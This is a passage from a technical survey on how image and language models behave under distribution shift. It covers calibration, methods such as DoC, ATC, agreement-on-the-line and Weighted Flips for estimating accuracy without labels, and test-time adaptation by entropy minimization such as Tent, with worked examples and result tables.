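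The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to cause errors, produced larger features instead of smaller ones and moved the predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages followed the pattern for blurred faces but predicted higher ages for faces with speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

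According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), growing outputs and drift towards a constant both occur, but under different conditions. Outputs keep growing if nothing limits the activations and the input moves out along a line. They drift towards a constant when inputs are high-dimensional, and in networks whose normalization layers keep activations within bounds. Normalization can't be the whole reason, since Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in networks without it. The exceptions they found suggest that the kind of shift matters at least as much. Scaling up an input enlarges its features, including the part the weights respond to, and an adversarial change deliberately adds to that part. Blur, rotation and unfamiliar drawing styles tend to weaken it. Nobody can yet predict how a given real shift will affect a network's outputs, which Kang and colleagues list as an open problem.

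### Newer image models

Most of these results come from older networks, and newer ones are calibrated differently even before inputs shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs, including ResNet-50, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On clear ImageNet pictures, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and only 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer.

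Under corruption, the older models' calibration error (ECE) rose with every step in strength, while the newer models' error fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected with ImageNet's original procedure, ECE also rose for the older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

The improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. A model that is 80% confident and 90% right on clear pictures may be 72% confident and 72% right on corrupted ones. It then looks perfectly calibrated, but only because its original underconfidence offsets the shift's push toward overconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence first can therefore make calibration worse on corrupted pictures. Temperature scaling on clear pictures cut ConvNeXt's ECE on such pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but at the strongest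 level of corruption it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 compared with no scaling.

The pattern also depended on the data. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error, as in older models. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge amounts of similar data, not from the network's design.

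Simulated corruption may not be typical of real shifts, so for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, tissue stain or camera trap location. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were clearly better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles still helped.

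For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the ordinary pictures used to choose the temperature, about one texture for every ten pictures. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this improved calibration under shift, even for X-rays and mammograms, and worked at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. However, it often made calibration worse on familiar data. Both results would be expected if the textures lower confidence on all inputs, which helps where accuracy has dropped and hurts where it hasn't.

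Without such additions, a temperature chosen on clean data can be useless. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model pretrained on satellite images had an ECE of 0.400 under simulated cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Models that match pictures with text are underconfident instead. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarity scores of CLIP and SigLIP give nearly uniform probabilities, even when the models are right. A model's confidence thus depends on how its scores are scaled, even without any shift.

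### Language models

It is harder to say what counts as a shift for language models, because their training data covers so much. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning. Their theory applies only to questions that resemble the training distribution, so they expect calibration to fail on one of their datasets, whose questions do not.

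Most people use models that have been further trained on human preferences, and this training seems to make calibration worse. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports this effect, along with poorer calibration on complex and unfamiliar tasks. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models tuned on pairs of better and worse answers were overconfident on unfamiliar data, mainly where their confidence was medium or high. Temperature scaling only partly corrected this.

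Calibration also depends on task difficulty. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Because confidence changed less than accuracy did, as in the invented fog example, a shift towards harder questions would produce overconfidence even in a model that looked well calibrated on a mixed set.

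Confidence corrections learned on one kind of question don't reliably carry over to another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction on some languages, using agreement between a model's sampled answers instead of labels, and tested it on others. The best version reduced ECE from 0.14 for raw token probabilities to 0.08. Another version, which relied on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when applied to a different kind of maths problem, probably because the link between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report their confidence on maths problems and tested them on science and trivia questions. The training helped in some cases, but calibration errors remained.

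## Estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels

It is easier to estimate how often a model is right across a whole dataset than how likely each answer is to be right, because errors in the individual probabilities can cancel out. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time on each of two equally large groups of pictures, but its confidence is 0.9 on one group and 0.5 on the other. It is badly calibrated on both groups, yet its average confidence of 0.7 matches its accuracy.

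Several methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Most need information from the labelled source data, but often only one or two numbers, which a model's maker could publish with the model. The usual measure of success is mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy.

### Average confidence and its corrections

The simplest estimator averages the confidence cᵢ over the n new inputs:

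estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ

Using the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate requires no outside information, and the estimate is right if the model's overconfidence and underconfidence on the new data cancel out. In the invented fog example, where accuracy fell from 82% to 44.5%, the estimate is 68%.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences, or DoC. It takes the accuracy on labelled source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

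estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on clear pictures, and its average confidence falls to 0.75 in fog. Average confidence estimates the accuracy in fog at 75%. DoC subtracts the 15-point drop in confidence from the 80% accuracy, which gives 65%. This corrects for the overconfidence the model already had on the source data, but not for any that the shift adds. The classifier in the earlier fog example was perfectly calibrated in clear weather, so DoC gives the same estimate as average confidence, 68%.

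To allow for the added overconfidence, Guillory and colleagues used labelled pictures with known corruptions to fit a line that converts a fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy. If accuracy had fallen by 2.5 points for every point that confidence fell on those pictures, the estimate for the fog example would be 82 − 2.5 × 14 = 47%.

They tested these estimators on 12 ImageNet classifiers and on natural shifts such as video frames, sketches and newly collected photographs. Assuming that accuracy stays the same as on the source data gave a mean error of 23 points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, plain DoC to 7.2 and DoC with the fitted line to 5.0.

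The line helps only if the new shift resembles those it was fitted on. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail, the estimation error was 38.9 points with a line fitted on synthetic shifts and 29.3 with one fitted on natural shifts. For two kinds of blur, the fitted line gave worse estimates than average confidence did.

### Counting the answers above a threshold

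Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replace the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence or ATC, has two steps:

1. On labelled source data, choose a threshold t so that the share of answers with a score above t equals the model's accuracy.
2. On the new data, take the share of answers with a score above t as the estimated accuracy.

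The score can be confidence or negative entropy. The following example uses confidence to score ten predictions on clear pictures and ten on foggy ones.

| Pictures | Confidence of the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Clear, 8 of 10 right | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.68, 0.55, 0.42 |
| Foggy, no labels | 0.98, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.63, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.37, 0.29 |

The model gets eight answers right in clear weather, so ATC sets the threshold at t = 0.60, which leaves eight answers above it. These need not be the eight correct answers, since only the numbers have to match. In fog, five answers lie above 0.60, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy. Average confidence and DoC both give 63%. ATC's estimate is lower because an answer whose confidence falls from 0.68 to 0.58 no longer counts, while the same fall barely changes the average.

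The table shows some of Garg and colleagues' results, in percentage points of error. They first applied temperature scaling on source data, and the ATC column uses negative entropy. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet's objects into broad classes, so the new pictures can show either the same kinds of object as in training or other kinds from the same classes.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
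| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Nonliving-26, same kinds of object | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in each case, but all three methods did worst on new kinds of object.

Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator works for every shift, and they use a toy classifier to show when ATC works. The classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the right label and another that usually does but not always, such as the background of a picture. With a suitable threshold, the errors and the low-scoring answers come only from pictures whose background is misleading. If such pictures become three times as common, errors and low scores triple, and ATC's estimate stays exact. But if the strongest values of the reliable feature are missing from the new data,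 ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Agreement between independently trained models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. It builds on Miller and colleagues' observation that when many models' accuracy on source data is plotted against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Models that are more accurate on the source data are then also more accurate on the shifted data, but drawing the line requires labels for both.

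Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that one can often draw nearly the same line without target labels. They computed how often two networks give the same answer, on source data and on shifted data, and plotted these agreement rates for many pairs. Where accuracies lay on a line, agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This gives a procedure:

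1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on source and target inputs.
2. Fit the slope a and intercept b in Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. For each network, estimate Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the points lie closer to a straight line.

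For fog on CIFAR-10, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with a source accuracy of 95% has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so its estimated accuracy under fog is Φ(0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239) = Φ(1.19), or about 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies, with a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, gives 87.4%.

A more accurate version also uses the target agreement of each particular pair. For networks h and h′, averaging the accuracy line over the two and using their agreement rates to replace b gives

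½[Φ⁻¹(T_h) + Φ⁻¹(T_h′)] = Φ⁻¹(A_T) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(S_h) + Φ⁻¹(S_h′)] − Φ⁻¹(A_S)}

S and T are a network's accuracies on the source and target data, and A_S and A_T are the rates at which a pair of networks agree on each. Each pair of networks gives one equation, in which only the two target accuracies are unknown. With at least three networks, there are enough equations to solve for every network's target accuracy by least squares.

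This version was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight shifts where Baek and colleagues found a strong linear relationship. Its error was larger on photographs from wildlife cameras (5.0 points) and images of cancer tissue (5.5 points), but ATC was off by about 12 points on both.

The method also includes a check that needs no labels. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the estimate is suspect. A line explained at least 97% of the variance in agreement on six of the shifts tested, but only 42% for the wildlife cameras and 23% for the tissue.

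It is unclear why this works, since two networks can agree on the same wrong answer. Accuracies also lie on a line for random forests and other older kinds of model, but their agreement rates lie on a different line. The method needs several networks, which is a drawback, although Baek and colleagues got errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets using only checkpoints from a single training run. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the idea to large pretrained models, and lists SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as another case where accuracies don't lie on a line.

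### Weighted Flips

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, estimate accuracy by modifying the model and counting how many of its answers change. Their method, Weighted Flips, uses entropy minimization, which updates a model so that its predictions on unlabelled data become more confident. This pulls the embeddings of the new pictures into tighter clusters. Pictures that the model classifies well tend to be clustered already, so few of their labels should change. The procedure is as follows:

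1. Classify 1,000 of the new pictures with the original model. Record each answer and the percentile of its confidence, cᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Adapt the model to the new data by entropy minimization for 1,000 steps. The version used here, RDumb, updates only the batch normalization layers and ignores pictures with high entropy.
3. Classify the same 1,000 pictures again and find the ones whose label has changed, or "flipped".
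4. Add up the initial confidence percentiles of the flipped pictures: WF = Σ cᵢ over the flips.
5. Convert the score x into an estimated accuracy, in percent: f(x) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

The weighting makes a flip count more if the model was confident at first. For example, 200 flips with an average percentile of 0.5 give a score of 100, so the estimated accuracy is f(100) = 3.6 − 32 + 75.66, or about 47%. With no flips, the estimate is 75.66%, close to a ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.1% on clear ImageNet pictures.

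Press and colleagues derived the conversion formula from labelled data by computing scores for ordinary ImageNet pictures and for pictures with several types of noise that they kept out of the test, then fitting a curve that relates the scores to the true accuracies. Once the curve is fitted, the method needs neither labels nor source pictures, but it assumes that flips and accuracy are related in the same way on new shifts.

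They tested the method with a ResNet-50 on 23 datasets, some divided into several parts, for a total of 326 splits. The mean absolute error was 5.75 points, 29.62% lower than that of the next best method, confidence optimal transport (COT). COT measures how far the model's outputs on new data are from those on source data. The table gives errors in percentage points for some of the datasets.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | Weighted Flips |
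|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 23.2 | 19.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 31.6 | 28.1 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to cause errors) | 45.1 | 41.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| NINCO (foreign classes) | 50.3 | 46.7 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
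| Deliberately obfuscated images | 99.9 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Average over all 23 datasets | 26.0 | 22.3 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 5.75 |

Weighted Flips has the best average because it rarely fails badly, although COT was more accurate on all four collections of corruptions and ATC was more accurate on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. The obfuscated images also worsen ATC's average, because the network assigned near-total confidence to answers that were almost all wrong. Without each method's worst dataset, the average error falls to 7.8 points for ATC, 7.2 for COT and 5.0 for Weighted Flips.

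ATC was at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, because the curve for Weighted Flips used labelled corruptions and ATC's threshold doesn't. DoC was probably at a disadvantage too. Its error is about 3.6 points below that of average confidence on most of the datasets, as one would expect if the comparison subtracted a constant instead of using the line that Guillory and colleagues fitted on known corruptions.

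Weighted Flips did worst on ImageNet-A and NINCO. NINCO's pictures belong to none of the ImageNet classes, so the true accuracy on them is zero. Weighted Flips gave an estimate of about 18%, and average confidence gave about 50%.

Press and colleagues also tried counting every flip equally, which raised the average error only slightly, to 6.3 points, so most of the information is in the number of flips. Stopping the adaptation after 500 steps instead of 1,000 reduced the error on ten of the datasets from 4.1 to 3.0 points, but stopping after 50 raised it to 10.1.

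The formula worked reasonably well for other ImageNet networks. For a Vision Transformer, the average error on those ten datasets was 6.6 points with the ResNet-50's formula and 4.2 after refitting. The method failed on CIFAR-10 because adaptation changed only between zero and five labels per dataset, which left almost nothing to count. The error there was 16.6 points even with a newly fitted formula.

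### Unequal classes and outside help

Uneven class frequencies cause further errors. A classifier trained on many pictures of some classes and few of others tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single threshold or temperature can make these errors cancel out on source data, but they no longer cancel out if rare classes are more common in the new data.

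In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested this on 197 shifts, with classifiers trained on classes of unequal size. Some classified the CIFAR pictures and others skin lesions, with test images from seven other collections. The mean error was 4.4 points for ATC, 7.3 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.4 for DoC.

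Setting a separate ATC threshold for each predicted class reduced the error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and adding a separate temperature for each class reduced it to 2.9. But when the test data contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections still left an error of 21.7 points, down from 27.0. Knowing how reliable each predicted class was on the source data is of limited use when the mix of classes changes that much.

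Good results on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that LEAP, an estimator that does well under label shift, had never been tested under covariate shift.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* argues that these methods share a weakness because they take all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions become biased under shift. It proposes adding guidance from a separate, more broadly trained model. The problem is worst on the obfuscated images, where the classifier is certain of nearly every wrong answer, so its confidence gives no sign of its errors.

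### Language models

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimated the accuracy of nine language models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of maths and science questions. At each position in an answer, they computed the entropy of the 20 most likely next tokens, then summarised these values with statistics such as the mean and the maximum. They trained a small classifier on some of the question sets to predict from these statistics whether an answer was right. To estimate accuracy on a new set, they averaged the classifier's predictions.

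They also applied ATC to one statistic at a time. When the score was the highest entropy in each answer, ATC had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for their trained classifier. An estimator designed for images therefore works on language models, though it still needs labelled questions to set the threshold.

The choice of labelled questions mattered more than the details of the classifier. After training on an easy set and a hard one, the classifier had average errors of 3 to 15 points, depending on the language model. With two sets of medium difficulty, the errors were 9 to 19 points. With only one labelled set, the median errors were 20 to 27 points, probably because a single set often contains too few right answers or too few wrong ones to learn from.

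Some of the estimates were accurate even when the classifier could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, because its mistakes averaged out over the dataset. A good estimate of overall accuracy therefore doesn't show which answers a model could safely use as pseudo-labels.

Results were less consistent for open-ended chat, where Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used scores from another language model in place of correct answers. They trained on ten categories of request and predicted the average score on the eleventh. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.79 to 0.91 for four of the nine models, but −0.22 to 0.54 for the other five. A model's results on maths and science did not reliably indicate which group it would fall into, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain the difference.

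Comparisons across models can also help. *Operadic consistency* (2026) computes a consistency score from a model's own outputs on questions that require several steps of reasoning. For each dataset, a line fitted on eleven models with known accuracy predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about 3 points on average. Fitting the line requires correct answers to the same questions, so the method can assess a new model on an existing benchmark but not on questions that nobody has labelled.

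## Updating a classifier by making its predictions more certain

Improving a model's answers without labels requires a training signal, and the simplest candidate is the entropy of the model's own predictions. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often. Their method, Tent (short for "test entropy"), updates a network so that its predictions on the new pictures have lower entropy, meaning they are more confident. Xiao and Snoek name Tent as one of two pioneering works in test-time adaptation, along with a method that trains on an auxiliary task.

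### How Tent works

Tent changes only a network's normalization layers. After standardizing a feature x with its mean μ and standard deviation σ, a batch normalization layer applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learned in training:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

For each batch of new pictures, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ignore the means and variances stored from training, and compute new ones from the current batch.
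2. Classify the batch and give out the answers.
3. Compute the average entropy of these predictions.
4. Compute how the entropy would change with each γ and β, and move them one small step in the direction that lowers it. Leave all other weights alone.
5. Keep the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

The first step is useful on its own, and researchers call it test-time normalization. Suppose a feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear pictures, and fog reduces these to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is then high for a foggy picture. Normalizing it with the stored statistics gives (1.5 − 4)/2 = −1.25, so the later layers receive an unusually low value. Normalizing it with the batch's own statistics gives (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same result as a value of 6 in a clear picture. This correction uses the new pictures but not the model's predictions about them.

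The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues left the rest alone because changing them freely could take the model too far from what it had learned. They also needed batches, because entropy on a single picture can be reduced to zero simply by giving all the probability to the current top label. Every picture in a batch uses the same scales and shifts, so a change that suits one also affects the others.

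### Which way the entropy gradient pushes

With two labels, we can work out the push on a prediction by hand. Let z be the logit, the log-odds of the first label, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

1. Differentiating with respect to p gives dH/dp = log(1 − p) − log p = −z.
2. Differentiating p with respect to z gives dp/dz = p(1 − p).
3. Multiplying the two gives dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

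Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it changes z by an amount proportional to z p(1 − p), which has the same sign as z. Any nonzero logit therefore moves further from zero, and a logit of exactly zero does not change.

The update can change answers only because all pictures pass through the same weights. A step that makes some predictions more confident also moves the logits of other pictures, sometimes past zero, which changes their answers. If the update acted on each logit separately, it would only move each one further from zero, and no answer would change.

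Training on pseudo-labels moves the logit in the same direction but by a different amount. The loss for a pseudo-label is −log p, where p is now the probability of the top label, and its derivative with respect to the logit is −(1 − p).

| Probability of the top label | Logit | Push from entropy, z p(1 − p) | Push from a pseudo-label, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
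| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pseudo-labels push the model hardest on its least certain answers, which are the most likely to be wrong. The usual remedy is to train only on pseudo-labels with a confidence above a threshold, say 0.9. Entropy minimization has a similar but milder effect, and it doesn't discard any pictures. Its push is weak for uncertain answers, peaks at about 0.22 when the confidence p is near 0.82, and fades again for answers that are almost certain.

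The same pattern holds with more labels. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derived a gradient for an average of several predictions. For a single prediction it reduces to

∂H/∂z_c = −Σ_c′ p_c p_c′ log(p_c / p_c′)

Each pair of labels contributes a push towards the more probable label. This push is scaled by the product p_c p_c′, so it is negligible unless both labels have substantial probability. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the total pushes on each logit are about +0.28, −0.14 and −0.14. Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that the direction for each pair depends only on which label ranks higher, so even a tiny, unreliable lead determines it.

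### How much comes from the statistics

The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' error rates. The CIFAR figures are for the strongest corruptions, and the ImageNet-C figures are averages over all five strengths. Pseudo-labels and Tent both use the new statistics.

| Data | Unadapted | New statistics alone | Pseudo-labels above a threshold | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
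| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | | 49.9% | | 44.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced the error by 26.5 points. The new statistics account for 23.5 of these (89%) and training on the model's predictions for the other 3.0 (11%). On CIFAR-100-C, the statistics account for 24.6 of 29.9 points (82%) and the predictions for 5.3 (18%). The two effects aren't simply additive, because training on the predictions did worse without the new statistics, and sometimes did no better than the new statistics alone.

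Guha Majumdar and Saha found a similar split when they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C with a larger network. At the strongest corruption level, new statistics raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%, and Tent raised it to 81.4%. Over all 75 combinations of corruption and strength, the average gain was 12.2 points with new statistics and 13.3 with Tent. Tent and two related methods each lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate.

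Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) reported in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* that the model's predictions contributed more on ImageNet-C. They measured mean corruption error, which expresses a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. New statistics reduced a ResNet-50's error from 76.7% to 62.2%, and entropy minimization reduced it further to 51.6%, so 42% of the gain came from the predictions. New statistics didn't help a ResNeXt-101, a larger network pretrained on 3.5 billion loosely labelled pictures (51.7% before and 51.8% after), but training it on its own pseudo-labels reduced the error to 40.9%.

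The entropy updates also seem to do something different from normalization. Wang and colleagues compared an adapted network's internal features with its features on clean pictures. Updating the normalization statistics made the features more like the clean ones. Tent made them less like the clean ones, but closer to those of a network trained on the true labels of the corrupted pictures. Still, certainty and improvement were only loosely linked, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in log loss on CIFAR-100-C.

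### Where Tent failed from the start

Wang and colleagues also tested Tent on digits. When a network trained on house numbers (SVHN) had to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), Tent reduced its error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the new data, and to 8.2% after ten. When the network was trained on handwritten digits and had to classify house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The unadapted network was right on fewer than three in ten of the house numbers, so making its predictions more certain mostly reinforced wrong answers. A method that also trained on the labelled source digits reduced the error to 38.7%, so it was possible to adapt to this shift.

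Tent gave no improvement on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, which are newer test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Error rates on both are higher than on the original test sets, so the data has shifted, but the images share no defect, such as fog or noise, that new normalization statistics could correct.

Updating all of the network's weights also never improved on the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer could help at first but then made the model worse. Updating most of the weights did help on VisDA-C, where a network trained on computer-rendered objects must recognise photographs. Wang and colleagues reduced the error there from 56.1% to 45.6% with Tent, and to 39.6% by updating everything except the final layer.

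### Wider tests

Rusak and colleagues tested entropy minimization and several kinds of pseudo-labels on many more networks. Their variant, robust pseudo-labelling, replaces the usual loss −log p with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the model's confidence in the pseudo-label and q is between 0 and 1. With two labels, this multiplies the push from a pseudo-label by p^q, which reduces the push most for doubtful labels. At q = 1, the push falls from 0.40 to 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9.

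The comparison of these signals used a ResNet-50 and four types of corruption kept apart from the main test. The unadapted network had a mean corruption error of 69.5%. Ordinary pseudo-labels reduced it to 53.8% without a threshold, 51.9% with a threshold of 0.5 and 52.4% with a threshold of 0.9. Entropy minimization reached 50.0% and robust pseudo-labels 49.7%. The robust version did best without a threshold, presumably because it already gives doubtful labels less weight, so it can use all the pictures. Updating the pseudo-labels after every step also helped, giving an error of 49.2%, compared with 54.0% when they were never updated.

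Strong networks also improved. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, was the best model on ImageNet-C at the time. Updating it lowered its mean corruption error there from 28.3% to 22.0%, and its error on ImageNet-R from 23.5% to 17.4%.

Rusak and colleagues then assembled ImageNet-D, which sorts pictures by style. The table gives error rates before and after adaptation.

| Style | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | EfficientNet-L2 before | EfficientNet-L2 after |
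|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% | 37.3% | 29.2% | 27.9% |
| Paintings | 65.1% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 40.9% |
| Clip art | 76.0% | 63.6% | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| Sketches | 82.0% | 73.0% | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Infographics | 89.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 94.3% |
| Quick drawings | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

They suspect that adaptation fails on infographics and quick drawings because the first pseudo-labels are so poor, but that can't be the whole explanation. On infographics, the ResNet-50 started with more errors than EfficientNet-L2, yet it improved while EfficientNet-L2 got much worse.

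Some of their results disagree with Wang and colleagues'. Updating all the weights of a ResNet-50 did help, reducing the error from 69.5% to 51.5%, though updating only the scales and shifts reduced it further, to 48.9%. For a small Vision Transformer, adapted with the same self-supervised objective used to pretrain it, updating all the weights worked best. The type of normalization also made a large difference. Group normalization computes its statistics from each picture separately, so it has no stored statistics to replace. Entropy minimization reduced a network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with group normalization.

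Adaptation also raised a ResNet-50's expected calibration error on ImageNet-C from 0.023 to 0.106, and from 0.029 to 0.187 at the strongest corruption level. After a network adapted to the strongest corruptions by entropy minimization, its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 74.2% to 68.0%, even with its statistics reset to suit clean pictures. The method also used some labels. Both entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labels collapsed if training went on too long, and Rusak and colleagues used labelled pictures with the four held-out corruptions to decide when to stop and how large the steps should be.

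### Current pretrained models

Many of these results are for networks with batch normalization. Vision Transformers and other newer designs mostly use layer normalization, which, like group normalization, computes statistics from each picture separately. On these models, Tent consists only of the entropy updates, so its gains can't come from new statistics.

Making a classifier's predictions more certain still improves accuracy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *DOME*, using a pretrained ViT-Base, a standard Vision Transformer, and the strongest level of corruption. The table gives accuracy. SAR leaves out uncertain predictions and favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. DeYO, from *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, uses more than entropy to choose which predictions to learn from.

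| Method | ImageNet-C | Fog only | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 65.7% | 59.2% | 44.9% |
| Tent | 59.6% | 2.3% | 63.9% | 49.1% |
| SAR | 62.7% | 69.1% | 63.3% | 48.7% |
| DeYO | 66.4% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 50.3% |
| DOME | 66.7% | 72.7% | 68.7% | 53.9% |

Tent's average result on ImageNet-C is misleading because fog was so different from the other corruptions. In fog, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. Across the other 14 corruptions, it rose by about 9 points on average, despite falling by 8 points in snow. DOME, Xu and colleagues' method, uses little more than entropy minimization, but it adds a second network that describes a picture's style or type of damage. That network had seen examples of the same 15 corruptions in training, so part of DOME's advantage comes from outside the classifier.

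Whether Tent fails in this way can depend on its settings. Ma and colleagues report results for a ViT-B/16 tested on the 15 corruptions one after another. Its average accuracy was 38.8% before updating. One version of Tent raised the average to 58.6%, and accuracy in fog from 54.3% to 68.2%.

Streams with very uneven class frequencies are harder for Tent. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), Tent was more stable on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, than on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, but still failed in several cases.

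In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) updated the model after each picture and restored its original weights before each new corruption. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy and ended with about 1.5% in fog in all 100 runs. Three newer entropy-based methods, including DeYO, did better on average, but their accuracy in fog fell below 5% in 33% to 66% of the runs. SAR never failed this badly. On a ViT-B/16, Tent averaged 51.0%, and the best of the newer entropy methods averaged 65.0%.

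Without the resets, Tent's average on the ResNet-50 fell to 1.3%, and the best of the other existing methods reached 27.3%. Hwang and colleagues' method reached 40.8%. It still relies on the predicted label, but it doesn't train towards greater certainty. Before new data arrives, it uses the original weights to compute a target for each class in embedding space. It then moves the embeddings of selected pictures towards the target for their predicted class. These targets stay fixed while the rest of the model changes. The method also keeps one picture for each predicted class, and restores the original weights if the model starts giving too many of these pictures the same label.

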